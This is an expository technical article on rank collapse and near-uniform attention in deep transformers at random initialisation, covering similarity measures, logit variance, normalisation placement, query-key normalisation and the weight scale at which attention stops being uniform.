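# Rank collapse and near-uniform attention in deep transformers at random initialisation

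## Transformers before training, and how to measure whether tokens have become alike

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The network keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors through a stack of layers. Information moves between tokens only in the attention layers, where each token receives a weighted average of transformed vectors from the tokens available to it.

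Before training, a transformer's weights are random, and attention averages tokens almost evenly. In a language model, each token therefore receives roughly the mean of itself and the tokens before it. Because these averages overlap, they differ less from one another than the tokens' original vectors do. A deep network repeats the averaging dozens of times, so the vectors of different tokens can move towards a single vector. Researchers call this *rank collapse* because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas first proved it in *Attention is not all you need* (2021), for networks made only of attention. Later work connected it with vanishing gradients and failed training.

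### Three tokens go through one block

In the sequence "the cat sat", each of the n = 3 tokens starts as a row of d numbers, called its embedding. The three rows form a matrix X with n rows and d columns. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, which had d = 512.

The attention layer multiplies each row x_i by three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It then compares the query of token i with the key of token j:

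a_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

This number is the *logit*, and d_k is the length of the list of numbers in a query. The division has a simple reason. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their inner product has variance d_k, so without it the logits would grow with the size of the layer. A softmax turns the logits of each row into positive weights that sum to one:

P_ij = exp(a_ij) / Σ_m exp(a_im)

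The sum runs over the tokens m that token i can attend to. In a model that predicts the next token, these are token i and all the tokens before it, which together form its *prefix*. A causal mask excludes later tokens by setting their logits to −∞, whose exponential is zero. "The" therefore puts all its weight on itself, "cat" splits its weight between two tokens, and "sat" splits its weight among three. Encoder models such as BERT have no causal mask, so every token attends to the whole sequence.

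The weights P_ij form the *attention matrix* P. Row i of P times the matrix of values is the weighted average that token i receives, and a last matrix W_O, the output projection, brings the result back to d numbers. With W short for the product W_V W_O, the whole layer is

Attn(X) = P X W

Multiplying by P on the left mixes rows, while multiplying by W on the right applies the same linear map to each row separately. Real models run several of these operations in parallel, called *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and attention matrix. The original transformer had eight heads of dimension 64. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and then applies the output projection, which is equivalent to a sum over heads, written by Dong and colleagues as Σ_h P_h X W_h.

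A *skip connection* then adds the layer's input to its output, giving X + Attn(X), so each token keeps its own vector alongside the average. Next, a feed-forward layer with its own skip connection multiplies each row separately by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. In the original model, the function sets negative numbers to zero. Many newer models use a gated version of the layer called SwiGLU, which computes two projections of each row, passes one through a smooth non-linear function and then multiplies the two entry by entry.

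The last ingredient is normalisation, which keeps the vectors from growing or shrinking without limit. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the version now common in language models:

RMSNorm(x) = x / √(‖x‖²/d)

After normalisation, every row has squared length d (a learned gain follows, but it starts at 1). The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of the vector's d entries and then rescales in the same way, so the two methods agree whenever that mean is zero. Because LayerNorm takes the mean over the entries of one token rather than across tokens, it does not remove what the tokens have in common.

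Suppose now that the three rows of X are already identical. Each row of P sums to one, and a weighted average of identical rows is the same row again, so PX = X whatever the logits are. The feed-forward layer and the normalisation apply the same function to every row, so the three tokens leave the block identical, and no later block of this kind can separate them. This is why it matters how quickly tokens approach full collapse.

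### Post-Norm and Pre-Norm

Designers can put the normalisation in two places. With F standing for the attention layer in the first half of a block and for the feed-forward layer in the second half, the two orders are:

Post-Norm: X_new = Norm(X + F(X))

Pre-Norm: X_new = X + F(Norm(X))

Vaswani and colleagues used Post-Norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compares Post-Norm and Pre-Norm at initialisation; its Pre-Norm network has one extra normalisation after the last block. Pre-Norm is now the standard choice, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). A newer arrangement, Peri-LN, normalises both the input and the output of each layer F (*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, 2025).

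The two formulas treat the skip connection differently. Post-Norm normalises the sum, so every layer receives rows of the same length and adds its output to them. In Pre-Norm the skip connection carries X forward unchanged, and X can grow as each layer adds to it. Papers sometimes write Post-Norm with the normalisation at the start of each step. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this, but its version is still Post-Norm because the skip connection carries the normalised rows.

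### What "random" means here

At initialisation, the entries of each weight matrix are independent random numbers, usually Gaussian, with mean zero and variance of about 1/d. With this variance, multiplying a row x by a weight matrix W roughly preserves the row's length. Each entry of xW is a sum of d terms, and its variance is ‖x‖² times the variance of a single weight. If ‖x‖² = d and the weights have variance 1/d, each entry of xW has variance 1, so xW also has squared length of about d.

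The widely used Xavier scheme sets the variance to 2/(n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the dimensions of the matrix, or 1/d for a d × d matrix. The constant varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use 1/(3d), while *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) gives the value matrices variance 1, far above the usual scale. These constants determine how much attention adds to the skip connection, so comparing results from different papers requires checking them first.

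The token embeddings are random as well. Independent random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) note in *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* that the overlaps shrink like 1/√d, which gives cosines of around 0.04 for d = 512. Apart from repeated words, which share an embedding, the tokens in an untrained network therefore start out about as different as they could be, and any similarity that appears later is produced by the layers.

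Transformers are worth studying at random initialisation for three reasons. First, the weights are independent of each other and of the text, so we can derive formulas by averaging over them, which is rarely possible once training has made the weights depend on the data. Second, training has to start from this state. Xiong and colleagues studied initialisation because Post-Norm models could not be trained with a large learning rate from the first step. Third, we can choose the scale of the initial weights freely, so a problem found at initialisation can be easy to fix. However, a property of the random network may not survive training.

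### Four ways to measure likeness

Strictly, rank collapse means that every row of X is the same vector. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Signal Propagation in Transformers* that this is slightly stronger than X having rank one. For example, the rows (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) form a rank-one matrix, but the three tokens differ. RMSNorm would map all three to the same vector, so after normalisation the rows of a rank-one matrix can differ only in sign.

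Papers define "oversmoothing" and "rank collapse" differently. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) reserves "oversmoothing" for tokens that become indistinguishable and "rank collapse" for tokens that fall into a low-dimensional subspace. In work on graph networks, *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2026) treats oversmoothing as a special case of rank collapse, with identical rows as its main example.

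The rank itself is useless as a gauge. A random matrix almost surely has full rank, as Nait Saada and colleagues observe, so every study of collapse needs a continuous substitute. The most convenient is *token similarity*, which Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and How to Make Them Go Deep*, defined. Let Π be the n-by-n matrix with 1/n in every entry. Then ΠX is the matrix in which every row has been replaced by the mean row, and

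t = ‖ΠX‖² / ‖X‖²

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squares of all entries. Token similarity is the share of the matrix's squared norm that lies in its mean row. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 exactly when all rows are the same.

A closely related measure is the *distance from the mean row*, ‖X − ΠX‖. Since ΠX and X − ΠX are perpendicular, ‖X − ΠX‖² = (1 − t)‖X‖² by Pythagoras. Dong and colleagues track a similar distance, from X to the nearest matrix with identical rows, but in a different norm.

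The third measure, the *average correlation* ρ, is the mean cosine of the angle between two different tokens. For tokens of equal length it carries the same information as t, and the derivation is short. Let every row have squared length ℓ². Then ‖X‖² = nℓ². The squared length of the mean row is 1/n² times the sum of all inner products x_i · x_j. That sum has n terms with i = j, each equal to ℓ², and n(n − 1) terms with i ≠ j, which average ρℓ². Since ΠX contains the mean row n times,

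‖ΠX‖² = n · (1/n²) · [nℓ² + n(n − 1)ρℓ²] = ℓ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Division by nℓ² gives

t = ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

or, solved the other way, ρ = (nt − 1)/(n − 1). Perpendicular tokens have ρ = 0 and t = 1/n. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens that is about 0.0005, and for any ρ from 0 to 1 the two measures differ by no more than this. It is therefore no surprise that Yu and Zhang saw nearly identical curves for both when they built untrained versions of BERT and its relative ALBERT with 100 layers. Both measures climbed to 1 with depth. Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and A Depth-Enabling Technique*, the published version of the work, call this climb "token similarity escalation". One caution applies to theoretical papers: the ρ of Noci and colleagues divides an expected inner product by expected lengths, which is easier to calculate than the expected cosine but not quite the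 same number.

The fourth measure, *effective rank*, comes from signal processing. In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli divide a matrix's singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) by their sum, compute the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares and take the exponential. The result lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. For their 4-by-4 example with a correlation parameter of 0.9, the formula gives about 1.5, although the ordinary rank is 4.

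The table uses three tokens in three dimensions to show how the measures change. When the rows of X are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), their mean is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which has squared length 1/3. Three copies of the mean row have squared norm 1 and X has squared norm 3, so t = 1/3, which matches the formula for ρ = 0. In the next rows of the table, the tokens become more alike step by step.

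| Tokens | ρ | t | ‖X − ΠX‖² | Rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2 | 3 | 2.83 |
| (1.2, 1, 1), (1, 1.2, 1), (1, 1, 1.2) | 0.988 | 0.992 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.53 |
| (1, 1, 1), three times | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From the first line to the second, the tokens become much more alike, but their distance from the mean row stays the same because the vectors have grown longer. The distance therefore means little unless we divide it by ‖X‖.

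Some papers subtract the mean row before computing effective rank, as *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) does by default. This suits a study of how many directions the activations vary in, but it hides collapse. After the subtraction, the first three lines of the table all have an effective rank of exactly 2.

### Gradual collapse, and likeness between sequences

The third line of the table is the typical case in practice. Its tokens are almost the same, but its rank is still 3. Yu and Zhang make the same point about a token similarity of 0.99, which is why they prefer t to the rank. Most theorems about collapse concern the limit of infinite depth, whereas in a network with 48 or 100 layers the similarity is still between its initial value and that limit.

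A single average also doesn't show how similarity is distributed among the tokens. Suppose 100 tokens have equal length, with half equal to one vector and half equal to a second vector perpendicular to it. Their token similarity is 1/2 and their effective rank is 2. If instead every pair of tokens has the same cosine, just under 1/2, token similarity is still 1/2 but the effective rank is about 88. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) reports such clustering in actual transformers, where many tokens, though not all, align perfectly with one another, and calls it partial rank collapse. For random weights, theorists often assume that every pair has the same cosine, because t alone then determines every inner product.

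All four measures compare tokens within one sequence. Earlier theory of random networks studied whether two different inputs, such as two photographs, grow more or less alike as they pass through the same network. Noci and colleagues stress this difference, and one kind of similarity can occur without the other. For example, a network might send every token of one sentence to a vector u and every token of another sentence to a different vector v. Similarity within each sentence would be 1, and the output would still distinguish the two sentences, but the network could no longer give different predictions at different positions. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) accordingly computes effective rank separately across video clips and across the tokens inside a clip.

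## Why untrained attention is close to an average over the prefix

If the logits for "the cat sat" were all equal, the rows of the attention matrix would be (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The *prefix-averaging matrix* C_n extends this pattern to n tokens:

(C_n)_ij = 1/i if j ≤ i, and 0 otherwise

Multiplying X by C_n replaces each token with the unweighted mean of its prefix. Mathematicians call C_n the Cesàro matrix. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) also uses this name in its study of how strongly each position influences an untrained model's output.

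Theorists often replace P with C_n, which treats the logits of an untrained model as equal even though they are not. This simplifies the mathematics because C_n is fixed, while P is random and depends on the tokens. Xiong and colleagues assume query and key weights of zero, which makes every logit zero and attention exactly uniform. Wang and colleagues keep the random weights and use C_n as an approximation. Its accuracy depends on how much the logits within a row differ.

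### The variance of a logit

Suppose every token has squared length d, as it does after RMSNorm, and the query and key weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/(3d). Wang and colleagues use this variance, which is also PyTorch's default for linear layers.

Each entry of the query q_i then has variance ‖x_i‖² · 1/(3d) = 1/3, and so does each entry of the key k_j. Since W_Q and W_K are independent, the product of a query entry and a key entry has mean zero and variance 1/3 · 1/3 = 1/9. The inner product adds up d_k of these products, which gives a variance of d_k/9, and dividing by √d_k removes the factor d_k. The *logit variance* is therefore

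σ² = 1/9

and the standard deviation is 1/3.

Both d and d_k have dropped out, so a wider model does not have smaller logits. Under the usual division by √d_k, the logits have mean zero but do not tend to zero as d_k grows, as Chowdhury argues they do. They do vanish in *How Does Attention Help?* (2026), which divides inner products of the tokens themselves by d. In a standard transformer, attention starts out nearly even because the weights are small enough, and larger weights can make it uneven. Weights of variance 1/d, for example, would already give σ² = 1.

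*Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) gives an early version of this argument for GPT-style models with d = 768, 12 heads and weights of standard deviation 0.02. It puts the logit variance at 0.0079, but its proof omits a factor of 12, the number of heads. Each query entry has variance 768 · 0.02² ≈ 0.307, and squaring this gives σ² ≈ 0.094, close to the 1/9 above.

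The softmax turns these small differences into moderately uneven weights. About two thirds of the logits lie between −1/3 and 1/3, and their exponentials lie between 0.72 and 1.40. When all the logits in a row are small, we can replace e^a with 1 + a, which gives

P_ij ≈ (1/i)(1 + a_ij − ā_i)

where ā_i is the mean logit in the row. *How Does Attention Help?* uses the same expansion. If "sat" has logits 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, the formula gives weights of 0.433, 0.300 and 0.267, and the exact softmax gives 0.439, 0.294 and 0.266.

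### A bound for every possible row

Let Δ be the difference between the largest and the smallest logit in row i. Then every weight in the row satisfies

e^(−Δ)/i ≤ P_ij ≤ e^(Δ)/i

To prove this, divide the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(a_ij):

P_ij = 1 / Σ_m exp(a_im − a_ij)

The sum has i terms. Each exponent lies between −Δ and Δ, so the sum lies between i·e^(−Δ) and i·e^(Δ).

We can also bound the error of the whole row. The *total-variation distance* between a row and the uniform row is half the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, which is the share of attention that would have to move to make the row uniform. This distance is at most tanh(Δ/4).

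The proof uses the ratios r_j = i·P_ij, which compare each weight with 1/i. Their average is 1. Call the smallest ratio α and the largest β, so that β = α·e^(Δ). The total-variation distance is the average of max(r_j − 1, 0). This function is convex, so between α and β it lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints, and the average is at most

(1 − α)(β − 1)/(β − α)

Substituting β = α·e^(Δ) leaves one unknown, α. The expression is largest at α = e^(−Δ/2), where it equals (e^(Δ/2) − 1)/(e^(Δ/2) + 1) = tanh(Δ/4). *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) proves a more general version for any two probability distributions, with Δ replaced by a distance called the Hilbert metric.

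In the "sat" example, Δ = 0.5 and the bound is 0.124, fairly close to the true distance of 0.106.

This bound holds for any logits, but it weakens as the prefix gets longer, because the largest and smallest values in a row of random logits become more extreme as the row grows. For independent Gaussian logits, Δ grows roughly like 2σ√(2 ln i), which is slow but has no upper limit. A single unusual token can also raise Δ for the whole row.

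### The typical error

For long rows it makes more sense to measure an average error. Define the *squared relative error* of row i as the sum of the squared differences (P_ij − 1/i)², divided by the sum of the squared uniform weights, which is 1/i. With w_j = exp(a_ij), and w̄ for the mean of w_1 to w_i, this is exactly

(1/i) Σ_j (w_j − w̄)² / w̄²

Now fix the query q_i. Each logit is then a weighted sum of Gaussian key weights, so it is Gaussian too, and the logits of perpendicular tokens are independent. (The variance depends on the length of the query. With d_k = 128 it typically differs from σ² by about an eighth, which the calculation ignores.)

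The exponential of a Gaussian with variance σ² has mean e^(σ²/2) and variance e^(σ²)(e^(σ²) − 1). The numerator measures the spread of i values around their own mean, and its expected value is that variance times (1 − 1/i). If we also replace w̄ in the denominator with e^(σ²/2), we get

squared relative error ≈ (e^(σ²) − 1)(1 − 1/i)

This is an estimate, not a guaranteed limit, because one step replaces w̄. *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) justifies that step for long rows. It proves that, for attention without a causal mask on perpendicular tokens, the softmax denominators concentrate around n·e^(σ²/2). The limiting variance of the paper's rescaled weights is e^(σ²) − 1. The factor (1 − 1/i) matters only near the start of a causal sequence, where the formula somewhat overestimates the value. For σ² = 1/9, it gives 0.059 in row 2, while the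 exact value is about 0.050.

Hayase and Karakida also split the variance into a part equal to σ², which is linear in the logits, and a remainder that behaves like independent noise. At σ² = 1/9 the linear part is about 95% of the total, which is why the simple expansion above works well.

The next table compares the two results for σ = 1/3. The second column gives the expected range of i independent Gaussian logits, and the third and fourth columns apply the worst-case bounds to that range.

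| Prefix length i | Expected Δ | Largest factor above or below 1/i | Bound on total variation | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 2.8 | 25% | 33% |
| 100 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 40% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 8.7 | 49% | 34% |
| 2,048 | 2.29 | 9.9 | 52% | 34% |

The last column hardly changes, because extreme logits are rare and have little effect on an average over the row. It measures a different quantity from the bound on total variation, so the two aren't directly comparable. For long rows of Gaussian logits, the total-variation distance approaches about 13%, far below the bound of 52%.

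An error of 34% still leaves attention very broad. One measure of how many tokens a row effectively attends to is 1 divided by the sum of its squared weights. This equals i for a uniform row over i tokens and about i·e^(−σ²) for a row whose logits are Gaussian with variance σ². For σ² = 1/9, that is 89% of the prefix.

### Similar tokens receive more even attention

So far the tokens have been perpendicular. Suppose instead that every pair has cosine ρ, and fix the query again. The logits in a row now have covariance ρσ² with one another, so we can write each of them as

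a_ij = σ(√ρ · g + √(1 − ρ) · z_j)

where g and the z_j are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The first term is the same for every token in the row. Adding the same number to every logit multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, and the softmax divides that factor out again. Only the second term affects the weights, so the effective logit variance is (1 − ρ)σ², and the squared relative error becomes

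(e^((1−ρ)σ²) − 1)(1 − 1/i)

With σ² = 1/9, the relative error of a long row falls from 34% at ρ = 0 to 24% at ρ = 0.5 and 11% at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the attention is exactly uniform.

In a deep network, averaging over the prefix makes tokens more alike, which brings the next layer's attention closer to a plain average. The approximation P ≈ C_n is therefore least accurate in the first layer and improves as collapse proceeds.

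### The mean matrix and a single draw

"Attention is uniform at initialisation" can mean either that the average of P over many random initialisations is C_n, or that P is close to C_n in one particular network.

The first statement is exactly true if all tokens have the same length and every pair has the same cosine. Under random keys, all positions in the prefix are then statistically equivalent, so the i expected weights in row i are equal. Since they sum to one, each is 1/i. This holds for any σ². Even if the logits were so large that each token put all its weight on one randomly chosen token from its prefix, the mean attention matrix would still be C_n, although individual tokens would not be averaging over their prefixes.

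The second statement depends on σ². To get the error of the whole matrix, we add up the squared errors of the rows and divide by ‖C_n‖². Row i of C_n has squared norm 1/i, so ‖C_n‖² = H_n, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The result is

‖P − C_n‖² / ‖C_n‖² ≈ (e^(σ²) − 1)(1 − S_n/H_n)

with S_n = 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n². For n = 2,048, H_n is 8.20 and S_n is 1.64, so the last factor is 0.80. With σ² = 1/9 the right-hand side is 0.094, and its square root is 0.31. An attention matrix from one random initialisation is about 31% away from C_n.

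Most of the error in this approximation disappears from the quantity that matters for collapse. In each row, the deviations from 1/i sum to zero, so they are perpendicular to the uniform row and their squared norm adds to that of C_n, raising ‖P‖² from 8.20 to about 8.97. But in the mean row, the deviations of the 2,048 rows almost cancel. For perpendicular tokens and a layer without a skip connection, token similarity after the layer is about ‖ΠP‖²/‖P‖², where Π replaces every row with the mean row. Wang and colleagues compute ‖ΠC_n‖² = 2 − H_n/n, which is almost exactly 2 here. Perfect prefix averaging therefore gives a similarity of 0.24, and adding the random deviations lowers it to 0.22.

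The spectrum of the attention matrix is also close to that of a uniform average. Without a causal mask, the uniform part has a singular value of 1, while Hayase and Karakida's results imply that the other singular values shrink roughly like 1/√n. The deviation from uniform attention is spread thinly over many directions.

The length of the attention output provides a test that does not depend on the mean of P. The average of i perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √i, so if attention averages the prefix, the standard deviation of its outputs should fall as 1/√i along the sequence. Chi and colleagues found this decline when they simulated the first layer of their GPT-style model. At late positions, random unevenness should multiply the output's variance by e^(σ²), an increase of about 10% in their model. That fits their observation that theory and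 simulation agreed well at the standard weight scale and overlapped completely when they made the weights ten times smaller. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) treats the same decline as a defect and corrects it by multiplying the output at position i by √i.

### A test in a 48-layer model

Wang and colleagues tested the approximation in the architecture from their training experiments. It is a decoder-only model in the style of Llama 2, with 48 layers, d = 512, four attention heads, SwiGLU feed-forward layers of width 1,536 and about 180 million parameters. The sequences have n = 2,048 tokens. For each layer, they averaged the attention matrix over 32 random initialisations and measured its distance from C_n, relative to the norm of C_n. The error was 2.7% in the first layer and 1.2% in the last, with a mean of about 2.1% over all layers.

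These figures apply only to the mean matrix. The calculation above suggests that a single network's attention differs from a prefix average by more than 3%. Even the measured difference between the mean matrix and C_n may be sampling error. The random error of an average over N independent draws is √N times smaller than that of a single draw, so 32 initialisations would leave some error even if the true mean were exactly C_n.

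The size of the sampling error depends on whether the results are averaged over the four heads and on how the logits are scaled. Wang and colleagues describe an average over initialisations but do not mention averaging over heads. The multi-head definition in their appendix divides the logits by √d, here √512, whereas the usual definition divides by the square root of the head width, here √128. Taken literally, their version lowers the logit variance from 1/9 to 1/36. The table shows the sampling error that the formula predicts for perpendicular tokens in each case.

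| Logits divided by | One draw | Mean of 32 initialisations | Mean of 32 initialisations and 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| √128 | 31% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| √512 | 15% | 2.7% | 1.3% |

Two of the four combinations that involve averaging reproduce the reported first-layer error of 2.7%. This calculation, which does not reanalyse the data, suggests that most of the reported error could be sampling noise. Using 128 initialisations instead of 32 would settle this, because sampling noise would halve and a real difference would remain.

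The smaller error in later layers also fits this explanation. If tokens become more alike with depth, the effective logit variance falls, and the noise falls with it. Under the (1 − ρ)σ² rule, a drop from 2.7% to 1.2% would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.8 in the last layer.

Wang and colleagues also compared the mean of PXXᵀPᵀ with the product of the means of its three factors, and again reported small errors throughout the network. This check is closer to what their similarity formula requires, because it involves products of attention weights, in which random deviations do not average to zero. For perpendicular tokens and σ² = 1/9, the deviations should change the mean of PXXᵀPᵀ by only about 2% in norm. They raise its diagonal entries by up to 12% but hardly affect the off-diagonal entries, which account for most of its norm.

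### Position encodings

The derivation ignores the order of the tokens within the prefix. Transformers usually receive this order through a position encoding, and how the encoding affects uniformity depends on its kind.

Rotary encodings, which many current language models use, rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position, so the logit between tokens i and j depends on the distance i − j as well as on their content. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that for independent Gaussian queries and keys the expected logit is zero at every distance, and argues against the view that rotary encodings build in a preference for nearby tokens. The logit does decay with distance when all queries and keys are vectors of ones, which are aligned before the rotation, but this decay is absent for random vectors.

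Chowdhury explains this geometrically. A Gaussian vector with independent entries of equal variance has the same distribution after any rotation, so each rotated logit has the same distribution as the original. Chowdhury also initialised the 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B with and without rotary encodings and measured how strongly each of 2,048 input positions affected the final output. The two profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. This supports the claim for the network as a whole, though it tests the attention matrices only indirectly.

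The symmetry argument treats each logit separately, which is enough when tokens are perpendicular. When tokens are alike, rotary encodings matter, because they rotate the keys of identical tokens at different positions by different angles. The logits then differ, and the common term no longer cancels completely. Rotary encodings therefore weaken the (1 − ρ) effect, and even fully collapsed tokens would not receive exactly uniform attention. Llama 2 has rotary encodings, but the equations of Wang and colleagues contain no position encoding. If their test model did use rotary encodings, growing similarity would explain less of the drop from 2.7% to 1.2%.

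Encodings that add a distance penalty to the logits concentrate untrained attention on recent tokens. ALiBi, for example, subtracts c·(i − j) from each logit, with a fixed slope c for each head. This multiplies each weight by e^(−c(i−j)) before the softmax normalises the row, so if the logits are otherwise zero, attention is a weighted average over roughly the last 1/c tokens. With c = 1/16, a token 16 positions back has 37% of the weight of the current token, and one 100 positions back has 0.2%. C_n then describes attention only for prefixes much shorter than 1/c. Averaging over initialisations does not remove this effect, because the penalty is the same in each.

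### Query-key normalisation

Many recent models apply RMSNorm to each query and key before taking their inner product. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 as examples. This is meant to stop the logits from growing too large during training, but it also fixes their size at initialisation.

Before training, the learned gains equal 1, so every query and key has squared length d_k. Each logit is √d_k times the cosine of the angle between its query and key. For random directions in d_k dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/d_k, so the logit variance σ² is 1 whatever the variance of the weights.

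This makes individual attention matrices much less even than the 1/9 that follows from weights of variance 1/(3d). The relative error of a long row rises from 34% to √(e − 1), or about 131%, so the deviation from the prefix average is larger than the average itself. The effective number of tokens falls from 89% of the prefix to 37%. By symmetry the mean matrix is still C_n, so a test like that of Wang and colleagues would also give an error close to zero here with enough initialisations. Greater similarity between tokens would still even out the attention. Without rotary encodings, the error of a long row would fall to about 32% at ρ = 0.9, close to the 34% for σ² = 1/9 at ρ = 0.

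## How large query and key weights must be before attention stops being uniform

At usual initialisations, the attention logits have a standard deviation σ between about 1/3 and 1, and attention is broad. Larger query and key weights increase σ. When σ is large enough, a few exponentiated logits outweigh all the others in the row, and the attention output is mostly an average of a few tokens instead of many.

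Giorlandino and Goldt calculated where this change happens when the weights are random. They studied encoder models, where every row of the attention matrix has n logits, and took the limit of infinite width and sequence length. They used the replica method, a standard but non-rigorous technique from statistical physics.

### Attention as a Random Energy Model

The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced the *Random Energy Model* in 1981 as a simple model of a disordered material. The material has a huge number of possible states, each with a random Gaussian energy E. The probability of a state is proportional to exp(−βE), where β is the inverse temperature. At high temperature the probability is spread over many states. Below a critical temperature the system freezes, and the few lowest-energy states hold most of the probability.

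A softmax row has the same form as a Boltzmann distribution, with tokens in place of states and logits in place of −βE. An attention matrix is therefore n such systems, one per row. Derrida's model assumes independent energies, but the logits in a row are correlated when the tokens are similar, so Giorlandino and Goldt extended the model to include this correlation.

The comparison also shows how large the logits must be. A material with N components has about e^N states, and its energies have a variance proportional to N. A row of attention has only n states, so ln n takes the place of N, and the logit variance has to grow like ln n. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore write

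σ = β√(ln n)

and keep β fixed as the sequence gets longer. Under the usual initialisation σ does not depend on n, so β slowly falls as n grows. For n = 2,048, √(ln n) is 2.76, and σ = 1/3 corresponds to β = 0.12.

### From squared weights to token similarity

The *participation ratio* of row i is the sum of its squared weights:

Y = Σ_j P_ij²

Giorlandino and Goldt call Y the inverse participation ratio. The effective number of tokens is 1/Y, so Y is 1/n for a uniform row and 1 for a row with all its weight on one token. If Y stays above a positive constant as n goes to infinity, a limited number of tokens receive a substantial share of the attention.

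This number also determines how much an attention layer without a skip connection raises token similarity. Suppose all tokens have squared length 1 and every pair has cosine ρ. The squared length of the average Σ_j P_ij x_j is a sum over pairs of tokens. Pairs of a token with itself have total weight Y and inner product 1, and all other pairs have total weight 1 − Y and inner product ρ. The squared length is therefore

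ρ + (1 − ρ)Y

For the inner product between the outputs of two different rows, the same calculation has Σ_j P_ij P_kj in place of Y. This sum is roughly 1/n, because the two rows put their large weights on different tokens, so the inner product stays close to ρ. The random value matrix preserves lengths and inner products on average, up to a common factor. Dividing gives the new average correlation:

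ρ_new = ρ / ((1 − ρ)Y + ρ)

Attention here averages the tokens, which removes the parts in which they differ and leaves the length of their shared part unchanged. This shortens the tokens and so makes them more alike.

Giorlandino and Goldt then calculate Y. For tokens of squared length 1, the critical value of β is

β_c = √(2/(1 − ρ))

When β is below β_c, Y tends to 0 and ρ_new is 1, so a single layer makes all tokens identical. When β is above β_c, Y tends to 1 − β_c/β and the tokens stay distinct. The factor 1 − ρ comes from the effective logit variance, (1 − ρ)σ², so more similar tokens need larger weights before attention stops being uniform.

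In the limit, ρ_new = 1 for any positive ρ. Exactly perpendicular tokens (ρ = 0) are a special case, because only the 1/n term of the inner product remains. The squared length is about e^(σ²)/n, so the new correlation is about e^(−σ²), which is 0.89 for σ = 1/3. The tokens now have a large common part, so the next layer brings their correlation practically to 1.

### Why the softmax denominator sets the boundary

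Each attention weight is a small fraction of the total as long as the softmax denominator Z = Σ_j exp(a_ij) stays close to its mean, which is n·e^(σ²/2) for perpendicular tokens. The law of large numbers keeps Z close to its mean when n is large, and Giorlandino and Goldt define β_c as the point where this law stops holding.

This is because a mean can depend on logits that a typical row does not contain. Exactly half of the mean of Z comes from logits above σ², which is σ standard deviations above zero. With n = 2,048 and σ = 1, a row has about 325 of these logits, and Z is close to its mean. With σ = 3, a row has about three. With σ = 5, only about one row in 1,700 has any, so Z is usually far below its mean, and its few largest terms dominate it.

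The largest of n Gaussian logits lies roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above zero. The logits that matter for the mean are therefore present only if

σ < √(2 ln n)

This is the same condition as β < √2, where √2 is the critical value for perpendicular tokens. The supplement to *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (Gao, Yang and Chen, 2026) obtains the threshold by counting how many logits lie near each value.

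For n = 2,048, the critical logit standard deviation is √15.25, or about 3.9. The logit standard deviation is proportional to the variance of the query and key weights, so raising it from 1/3 to 3.9 requires weights with about 12 times the usual variance, or 3.4 times the usual standard deviation. In a model with query-key normalisation, larger weights do not raise the logit standard deviation.

The change is gradual in sequences of realistic length. The sum of the squared exponentials depends on even rarer logits, around 2σ², and a typical row no longer contains any of these once σ exceeds half the critical value. Beyond that point, the fluctuations of Z are no longer Gaussian. Giorlandino and Goldt therefore expect their formula for uniform attention to be accurate only up to β_c/2, which for 2,048 tokens means a standard deviation of about 1.95. At that point, Gao and colleagues' formula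 for Y gives about 1/√n, so a row effectively attends to about 45 tokens, which is far from uniform, although attention has not yet frozen.

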